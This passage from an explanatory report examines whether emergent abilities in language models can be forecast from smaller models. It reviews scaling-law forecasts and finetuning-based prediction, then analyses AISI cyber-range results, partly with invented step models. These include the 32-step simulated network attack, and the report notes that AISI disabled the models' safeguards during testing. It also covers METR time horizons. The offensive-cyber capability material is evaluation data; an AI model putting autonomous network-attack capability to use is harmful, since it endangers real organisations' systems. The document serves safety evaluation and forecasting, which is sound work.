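The two probabilities add up to less than 1 because the model can also continue with text that is neither option. The loss on the correct option improves, as a scaling law would predict, but every score that compares the options gets worse. This could happen if a model learns what a plausible answer looks like before it learns which plausible answer is right.

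To find out how much this matters in practice, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For every question, they measured how closely each quantity in the chain followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they found:

| Quantity | Questions on which its correlation with compute exceeds 0.75 |
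|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Correct option's share | About 40% |
| Brier score | Little or no lower than for the share |
| Accuracy | Lower still |

These are rank correlations, so converting a log-probability into a probability cannot change them. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

The last drop occurs partly because a model's accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. If the smallest of eight models gets a question wrong and the other seven get it right, the correlation between accuracy and compute is only 0.58, even though accuracy never falls as compute increases. The drop from 90% to 40% is harder to explain this way because the share is continuous. The share tracks compute less closely because it depends on the wrong options as well as the right one.

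This result undermines part of the 2023 critique because it shows that scores on a continuous metric can still be hard to predict. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, but here it did not restore the link between scores and compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out across questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them was competing with the correct option, and the average probability of the wrong options doesn't show whether this was the case. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope that such forecasts are possible. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the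 researchers leave open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends.

A forecaster who wants only the total score can try to extrapolate it directly. The total may follow a trend even if scores on many single questions do not.

### Extending a trend that has already begun

OpenAI published the best-known forecast in 2023, with GPT-4. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, recount that OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models, which had used about a thousandth of the compute, and extended it to GPT-4's results on the programming problems of HumanEval. (Hu and colleagues put the ratio at less than one ten-thousandth.)

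OpenAI predicted the mean of the logarithm of the pass rate, which gives extra weight to hard problems. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. Zero has no logarithm, so the calculation works only for problems that a model solves at least occasionally. OpenAI also noted that results on single problems could get worse with scale while the overall trend stayed smooth. Hu and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not disclose its method, and OpenAI acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities.

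Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, published a comparable method in full. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three different collections of text. They first fitted a scaling law to predict loss from compute and the number of training tokens per parameter. They then related loss to the average error rate on 17 tasks:

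error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

The researchers estimate the constants ε, k and γ from the small models. The formula generalises the critique's simple model of exact match, in which ε and k are both 1 and γ is the length of the answer.

For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took 20 times as much compute as all the models behind the forecast together, the predicted average was remarkably accurate. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse:

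| Training text | Miss on the 17-task average | Miss on ARC-Easy | Miss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 82% |

These figures are percentages of the true error rate. If a model got 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast that was off by 80% would have been either 54% or 6%.

Averages are probably easier to forecast because the irregularities of individual tasks cancel out, but this also makes them of little use for predicting a jump on a single task. If one of the 17 tasks jumped by 50 percentage points, the average would rise by only about three.

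The accuracy of the predictions also depended on starting from a fairly large model. When Gadre and colleagues left out their 1.4-billion-parameter model, which widened the gap in compute to more than 200 times, the error on the RedPajama average grew from 0.05% to 10.6%. They had also limited the average to 17 of 46 tasks, keeping only those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points or more above chance. This excludes tasks on which scores jump, such as MMLU.

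Meta used a similar two-step forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP each and related their compute to their loss on the correct answers in ARC-Challenge. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. The 405-billion-parameter model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the most used for any of the small models, and did only slightly better than the forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues found that results on single ARC-Challenge questions correlate poorly with compute, so overall accuracy can evidently be forecast even when results on single questions are noisy.

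However, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small ones, to draw the S-shaped curve. Someone trying to forecast an ability that no existing model has would have no points for the upper part of the curve. Meta also showed the forecast for only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that forecasters should skip the loss altogether, because an error in the first step carries over into the second. They rescale each multiple-choice score so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and then fit

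−log(score) = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The critique's model of exact match has the same form, with parameters in place of compute. Suppose that a rescaled score is 10% and then 20% when compute quadruples. The formula forecasts about 37% for a model with 6.7 times as much compute again.

That multiple is the longest extrapolation Krajewski and colleagues tested. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and checked it on larger ones, across twelve benchmarks. Its predictions were off by two percentage points of accuracy on average and by 5.6 points at most, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A more flexible formula that allowed one bend did better on six benchmarks and worse on the other six, and its average error was slightly larger. But the researchers left out every run that scored less than five points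 above chance, because such scores were too noisy. They were therefore forecasting how an ability would grow once it had appeared.

Another approach, observational scaling laws, uses existing models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed it, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes it. They took benchmark scores for about 100 public models and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated scores into a few underlying scales. They report that agentic and reasoning behaviour can be predicted from a model's position on these scales. Pooling many model families fills gaps between model sizes that would hamper a study of a single family. The forecasts assume that future models will show the same relation between the old scores and the new ability, but new training methods could change that relation.

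### Starting from models that fail

Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores zero or does no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues handled zero scores with PassUntil, which samples answers until one passes. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mix of code and general text. In each series, they forecast the largest model's success rate from the smaller models' results. They report making the forecast for code generation before training the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

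One way to extend the trend from smaller models is to average their success rates on all the questions and fit a line to the averages. Another is to fit each question separately and then combine the forecasts. In the second method, the loss on the correct answer helps with questions that small models almost never solve.

| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from averages | Forecast question by question |
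|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Films in emoji, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper highlights a deviation of 0.05%, which is the best of these results. On the emoji task, which BIG-bench lists among its breakthroughs, the question-by-question forecast was 19% too high, and the simpler method did better.

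Even so, the researchers found a usable trend where an ordinary test would have recorded almost all zeros, though they did not extend it very far. The 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest, and it still failed more than 99% of the time on two of the tasks. The experiment shows that researchers can measure and extend the low, flat-looking part of a curve, but it did not test whether the same trend would predict the steep part.

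Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, and the results give a reason for doubt. On five of the tasks they saw accelerated emergence, meaning that success rates outpaced the straight-line trend. The other three lacked usable measurements for the smallest models. The researchers fitted curves to these results afterwards and did not claim to have predicted them.

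They could, however, rule out the explanation that this kind of acceleration comes from needing to get many steps right. If each step follows the usual trend, progress on the whole task must slow down relative to a straight line, because the steps that improve fastest drive the early gains and the slowest one then holds the task back. Needing many correct steps can still make a plain accuracy curve steep.

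Their own suggestion is that a network may contain two circuits (parts that each carry out a method of solving the task), and that the better one determines the result. An invented example shows why this would defeat a forecast:

| Relative model size | Success rate of circuit A | Success rate of circuit B | Forecast from the first two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | Almost 0 | |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.7% | |
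| 100 | 4.3% | 28% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 73% | 8.2% |

Both circuits improve smoothly and follow the standard formula exactly. Even with perfect measurements of the two smallest models, someone would forecast 4.3% for the third, when the actual figure is 28%. Hu and colleagues warn that the trend among small models may reflect one circuit that a second, still unnoticed circuit will overtake. They tested this only by showing that a two-circuit formula fits their curves better than a one-circuit formula. A formula with more adjustable constants usually fits better, and they call their own validation superficial.

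PassUntil does not suit multiple choice. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does. It showed that when models are finetuned on a task, their scores start to rise at a higher pretraining loss, and so in weaker models, than with prompting alone. The rise begins earlier with more finetuning examples. The researchers could therefore observe the rise in weak models and predict when it would happen without finetuning.

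Their formula has a flat part and a sloping part:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score of a model that lacks the ability, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A sets how steeply it rises after that. Finetuning moves E according to

E = k × (log D)^α + c

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and c are constants. The researchers finetuned copies of a model on several amounts of data, fitted all the constants at once, and then set D to the handful of solved examples that a prompt would contain. This gives the loss at which prompted models should start to succeed.

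They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They used saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which scored at chance when prompted, to forecast where the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would start to improve. On all four benchmarks, the forecast fell within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their standard for success. By leaving out more and more of the stronger copies, they then measured how early a forecast could succeed:

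| Benchmark | Compute of the first model to show the ability, relative to the strongest model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is a little generous because it counts the earliest successful forecast, even though a later one made from stronger models narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues also rescored MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability of the correct answer, and the abrupt rise remained. Changing the metric would therefore not have given warning of the rise on these tests, but finetuning did.

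The researchers made one real forecast. On APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16%. From finetuning results, the researchers estimated that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no larger Llama 2 model. The predicted threshold was a loss only 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model.

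Nobody knows why finetuning makes the rise happen earlier. It may bring out an ability that the weak model already has, or it may speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later. Snell and colleagues suspect that the method will work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, because finetuning on a limited set of examples often fails to improve general ability.

A simpler option is to use performance on an easier task to predict when models will manage a harder one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who use small-scale tests whose scores correlate strongly with abilities that appear later. Choosing the easier task is difficult because researchers can confirm the correlation only with models that already have the ability, and must then hope that it carries over to an ability that no model has yet.

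### How often trends hold

Successful forecasts may make performance look more predictable than it is, since researchers tend to choose tasks that suit their method. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen 17. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores declined, rose and fell, varied too widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

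The 61% figure is better read as the probability that someone forecasting an arbitrary task from small models will find no trend to extend, not as the share of abilities that are unpredictable. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and a task may show no trend because it is too hard for all of them. Choosing tasks on which small models beat chance does not remove the problem. CommonsenseQA was one of the 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues kept, and its scores went up and down in their models.

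In another group's models, CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both groups tested and found clear differences on three. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

The text used to measure loss also matters. When loss is measured on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on C4 follow the same curve on HellaSwag as models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. When loss is measured on program code, the C4 models seem to do much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss, probably because a model trained on web prose has to be quite good overall before it predicts code that well.

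The Apple results look much more encouraging, but the two groups studied different questions. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, popular benchmarks and models with up to 17 billion parameters, and left out low scores. Under those conditions, accuracy followed a simple formula as compute increased by another factor of 6.7. Lourie and colleagues show how often researchers would find no such formula if they chose the conditions less carefully.

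*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the trouble with small models to poor tuning. Before training a model, a developer has to choose hyperparameters, such as how large each adjustment to the network should be. Small models turned out to be very sensitive to these choices. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see one, but it was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

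If developers do equally little tuning on all their models, the small ones will fall further short of their best possible performance than the large ones. A curve through the results would then start too low and rise too steeply. This might explain some apparent jumps, although the paper does not test it.

Good tuning did not make long extrapolations safe. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes, because the small models contain little information about the irreducible loss, or floor. Two invented curves show the problem:

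| Relative model size | Loss if the floor is 1.5 | Loss if the floor is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 1.68 |

No realistic set of small experiments would tell these curves apart, yet they differ by 0.2 at the largest size. On the tests that Du and colleagues ran, a gap that large could easily be the difference between scoring at chance and scoring well above it.

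The same uncertainty affected the paper's comparison of two network designs. One design stayed ahead at every size if the researchers assumed that both had the same floor, but the other eventually overtook it if they let the floors differ. They conclude that small experiments are good for deciding which of two designs is better near the sizes tested, as long as the training text stays the same. They see only a limited ability to predict large-scale results when the text changes.

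### Forecasts made before the result was known

The forecasts differ in how far ahead they reached and in whether anybody could have known the answer:

| Forecast | Timing | Gap in compute | What smaller models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on HumanEval | In advance, by OpenAI's account | About 1,000 times | Solve some problems |
| Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge | Before pretraining, by Meta's account | 3,800 times | Older models supplied the upper part of the curve |
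| Hu and colleagues, code generation | In advance, by their account | About 2.6 times | Succeed rarely |
| Hu and colleagues, accelerating tasks | Fitted afterwards | None | Succeed rarely |
| Gadre and colleagues, 17-task average | Checked on models left out of the fit | 20 times | Beat chance on every task |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | Checked on models left out of the fit | Up to 6.7 times | Beat chance by five points or more |
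| Snell and colleagues, four benchmarks | Checked on models left out of the fit | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Guess |
| Snell and colleagues, APPS | In advance, never checked | Not tested | Solve almost nothing |

The two longest-range forecasts both concerned abilities that existing models already had to some degree. When the smaller models could only guess, the longest successful forecast covered a 4.3-fold increase in compute. Accuracy on three-digit addition jumped between the two largest GPT-3 models, which differ in compute by a factor of about 13. To get a warning by finetuning, a developer making a similar leap would need several models in between, or copies saved during the large model's training.

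Most of these forecasts date from 2023 and 2024, so they are no longer a good guide to what the largest models can do. They also mainly cover the effects of pretraining. Gadre and colleagues did not study later training, and a forecast based on pretraining loss would have predicted little of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

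## Partial progress and full success in tests of dangerous capabilities

Governments and developers also test whether models can do harmful things, such as attack a computer network. Full success matters most because an attack that stalls halfway usually does less damage, but partial progress might give a warning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures both partial progress and full success on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over 10 attempts and never finished. A month later,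 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

The better model got about a third further through the steps than the previous model, but counting only finished runs made the ability seem absent in the previous model and present in the better one.

### If all 32 steps were equally hard

Suppose a model completes each step with the same probability p, independently of the others, and a run ends at the first step it fails. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then p³², as with exact match on a 32-token answer. Raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to about 98.4% would double the expected share of finished runs, from 30% to 60%.

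The same assumptions give the average number of completed steps. A run completes step k only if it gets through all of the first k, so

average steps = p + p² + … + p³²

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95.3% | 16 | 22% |
| 96.3% | 18 | 30% |
| 98.4% | 25 | 60% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

These rates include steps that a model passed after failing at first. A model can often try again because the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. With a 50% chance of success on each try and five tries per step, a model would pass 97% of the steps. A model could therefore reach a rate of 96.3% while making frequent mistakes.

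### The finishes that Opus 4.6 did not have

According to the table, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about a fifth of its runs, so Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten, but it finished none. If the true rate were 22%, ten runs would produce no finishes about 9% of the time, which is too often to rule out equal steps.

The point at which the runs stopped is better evidence. If every step carried the same risk of failure, unfinished runs would stop early more often than late, because fewer runs would reach the later steps. Their expected average would be at most 15.5 steps, however good the model, and about 12 for a model that finishes a fifth of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, which averaged 16 steps. If every step carried the same risk, the chance of no finishes and an average that high would be below 1%, whatever that risk was.

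Other models also finish less often than their averages imply. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI:

| Model | Average steps | Finishes expected in 10 runs | Actual finishes | Average steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 | About 15 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 4.6 | 3 | About 18 |

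The last column is calculated from the others. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven runs. CAISI also reports that the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. If every step were equally difficult, that average would imply about eight complete runs in ten, but the two highest counts CAISI gives are six and seven.

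Something seems to have made runs stop in the middle more often than equal steps would. One very hard step could do it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model passes 31 of the steps 99.5% of the time and that only step 17 is difficult:

| Success on step 17 | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.4 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 16.0 | 4% |
| 40% | 21.0 | 34% |
| 80% | 26.7 | 68% |

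The second and third rows are close to the records of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Between the first two rows, success on the hard step rises fiftyfold, but the average number of steps completed rises by barely half a step, because nearly all of the average comes from steps the model could already do. Partial credit therefore gives little warning in this case. Counting steps gives the most warning when the steps are about equally hard. When they aren't, a tester would learn more by starting many runs just before the hard step.

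Runs could stop in similar places for reasons other than a hard step. AISI stops each run at 100 million tokens, and runs that use up their budget at a similar rate would do so even if no step were especially hard. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that three of the five models they compared on The Last Ones, including Opus 4.6, were still gaining steps at the limit, so the budget probably explains why some runs didn't finish. Steps may also depend on each other, for instance if an early mistake makes several later steps harder.

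AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that another model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI adds that we can't tell from such curves whether a model lacks a technical skill or can't sustain a long plan. The published averages make it unlikely that the steps are equally difficult and independent of one another, but we would need a record of where and why each run ended to know whether one step was responsible.

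### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true finishing rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 31% after no finishes, from 7% to 65% after three, and from 26% to 88% after six. Under the equal-step model, three finishes in ten are therefore compatible with a success rate per step from about 92% to 98.7%.

This weakens the most quotable result, that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. If two equally good models make ten attempts each and finish three times in all, one of them will have all three finishes about 21% of the time. A model that finishes one run in ten on average will fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been able to finish occasionally. The increase from 3 to 6 finishes between the two Mythos checkpoints is even weaker evidence of a real improvement, because equally good checkpoints would differ by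 at least that much about 37% of the time.

Published counts also shift slightly. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May figure was 3 of 10.

The later results make luck a poor explanation of the overall trend. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 later finished it too. But the ten-run tests can't show whether the finishing rate jumped between two particular models or had been rising for a while before anyone saw a success.

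In CAISI's assessment, partial and full scores also diverge on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real software flaws and gives credit for progress through several levels of severity. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but reached the most severe level on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. The 32% alone does not show how close Kimi K3 was to full success. But a test that counted only full success might have given zero to both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which scored 24%, and so missed their measurable progress below the top level.

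### A jump that AISI did not expect

AISI later built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports results for its hardest range, a better-defended network in which the designers had planted no route for the attacker. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its completed runs.

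Small samples are much less of a problem here, because eleven successes out of eleven put the true rate above about 71%, with 95% confidence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Performance rose steeply between neighbouring models, and experienced testers failed to foresee the rise. These are the two properties claimed for emergent abilities, and both are present here, at least in the score.

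It is harder to say what changed in the models. With no planted route, the designers had no ready-made chain of steps like the 32 in The Last Ones, which makes partial progress harder to define. GPT-5.6 Sol could have been one step from success or nowhere near it. A setup error also gave the Astra models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which made the task easier. (If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the comparison between the models is still fair.)

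The result also comes from a fairly easy version of the task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' safeguards and that the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. The network was small and fully on-premises, unlike those of most real organisations.

### How METR turns passes and failures into a curve

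Averaging over many tasks can also give a smooth measure of progress. The evaluation organisation METR does this with its time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by the time a human expert needs. The model itself may be much faster or slower.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. (For some tasks it relies on estimates.) It then runs each model six times on each task and scores every run as a pass or a failure. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve that turns the human time into a predicted probability of success. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

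success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the rate is one half. Each run contributes only a 0 or a 1, but the fit reduces hundreds of them to two numbers, and a slightly better model gets a slightly larger h.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, read at a higher point. Solving the formula for a success rate of 0.8 gives

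80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the curve is flatter, the two are further apart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values, taken from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
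| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.4. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could be noise, and METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends over the longer run. If the difference is real, Opus 4.6 improved on the earlier model at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

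For Opus 4.6, b is about 0.6, so the formula would put its 99% horizon at around 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could change the result.

### Why the latest values are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a tester needs enough tasks that the model fails. METR has few such tasks left. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks used in the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026, it also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert, this was still the page's last logged update in October.

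AISI ran into the same problem with its time horizons for cybersecurity. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but the results understate what the newest models can do, since these gain the most from more tokens.

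The choice of tasks also affects earlier estimates. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so part of any trend in time horizons reflects the testers' choice of tasks.

Even the aggregate trend has changed unexpectedly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that its 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

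### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that a model solves every two-hour task half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR says the actual pattern is between these two. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

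Chance can't explain why GPT-5's six attempts all succeeded or all failed on so many of those tasks. If the model had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, this would happen on only about 3% of them. Tasks that take people about equally long can evidently differ enormously in how hard they are for a model.

A steady trend in the horizon can therefore hide large jumps on single tasks. If a model with a four-hour horizon and a b of 0.6 attempts ten eight-hour tasks, the curve predicts a 40% success rate. This could mean that the model always solves four of the tasks and never solves the other six. If the next model's horizon is twice as long, the predicted rate rises to 50%, which may mean that one more task has gone from never solved to always solved. Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not show which task. If only one of the six unsolved tasks is dangerous, and nothing else is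 known about them, it has a one-in-six chance of being next.

Opus 4.6 did much worse on The Last Ones than METR's curve would predict. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives the model a success rate of about 42% on tasks that take people 20 hours. AISI thinks The Last Ones would take people that long, and Opus 4.6 finished it in none of ten attempts. The comparison is rough because the task is not part of METR's set, AISI used its own setup, and the interval around the 12-hour estimate is very wide. A low score on one task also doesn't contradict METR's curve, which describes an average over tasks.

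Counting the tasks a model has "unlocked" brings back the problem of cut-offs. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as unlocked if a model solves it in at least two of five attempts, so one lucky run isn't enough. A model with a 10% success rate meets this threshold 8% of the time, and one with a 50% success rate meets it 81% of the time. A task can therefore appear to switch from locked to unlocked while the success rate climbs gradually. To guard against that, they also measured reliability, the share of attempts that succeed on tasks already unlocked. On five of six benchmarks, newer models unlocked more tasks and solved the unlocked ones more reliably. On the sixth, HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning, they unlocked more tasks with no clear gain in reliability.

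## What each reading implies for foreseeing dangerous capabilities

Emergent abilities worry people who work on AI safety because a harmful ability might appear in the way that arithmetic did. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some harmful capability will be absent in one model and present in the next.
2. Test scores from earlier models will not reveal that it is coming.
3. Developers may therefore train or release the new model without being prepared for it.

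Ganguli and colleagues made this argument in February 2022. In one of their examples, a series of Google models that write programs, the success rate hardly moved as the models grew about a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. They admitted that their examples were fairly harmless. They expected developers to keep building larger models anyway, since predictable loss makes a larger model a safe investment even if nobody knows which specific abilities it will have.

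Jacob Steinhardt's *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) starts from Anderson's essay "More Is Different". In the summary of his series, *More Is Different for AI*, he concludes that machine learning will keep changing qualitatively as it grows, because it has done so before. This is better evidence that such changes will happen than that they will be hard to predict. A little uranium does nothing remarkable and a large, dense lump starts a chain reaction, but physicists can calculate the critical mass beforehand.

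*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the closest thing to an official view today. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full control of the content. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl call the way models acquire new capabilities "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Both statements could be true even if no capability appears suddenly and every jump in the 2022 papers was an artifact of scoring.

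### Three readings of a jump

The first two steps look quite different depending on what lies behind a jump:

| Reading | Is the capability absent, then present? | Do earlier models give warning? | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual and forecastable | Only because people draw a line somewhere | Yes | Forecast the crossing and agree on limits beforehand |
| Gradual, but the score that matters can't be forecast | In practice, yes | Some, if testers measure partial progress | Test often, give partial credit, keep a safety margin |
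| Abrupt in the model | Yes | Little or none | Test during training and contain the model before the results are in |

Different capabilities may belong in different rows, and a developer usually doesn't know which row applies to a capability that no model has yet.

The third step doesn't follow automatically from the other two. A developer with an excellent forecast may go ahead anyway because its competitors will, and one that treats every new model as if it were dangerous can be prepared without any foresight.

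According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead in developing highly capable models. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under these conditions, a forecast improves safety only if it changes what several companies do.

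### If progress is gradual

An optimist can use the metric-artifact critique to reject the second step. If jumps come from strict scoring, a developer who scores the same tests more finely will see a dangerous capability approaching and have time to build safeguards.

Anthropic made a similar assumption about its own tests. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous threshold. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions anyway. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

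The usual reply to optimists is that even a smooth curve can cross a dangerous level between two releases. Under the simple power-law model, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition would rise from 8% to about 50% with four times the compute, without any sudden change. If 50% were the dangerous level, a developer could test one model, find it well below that level, and cross it with the next model.

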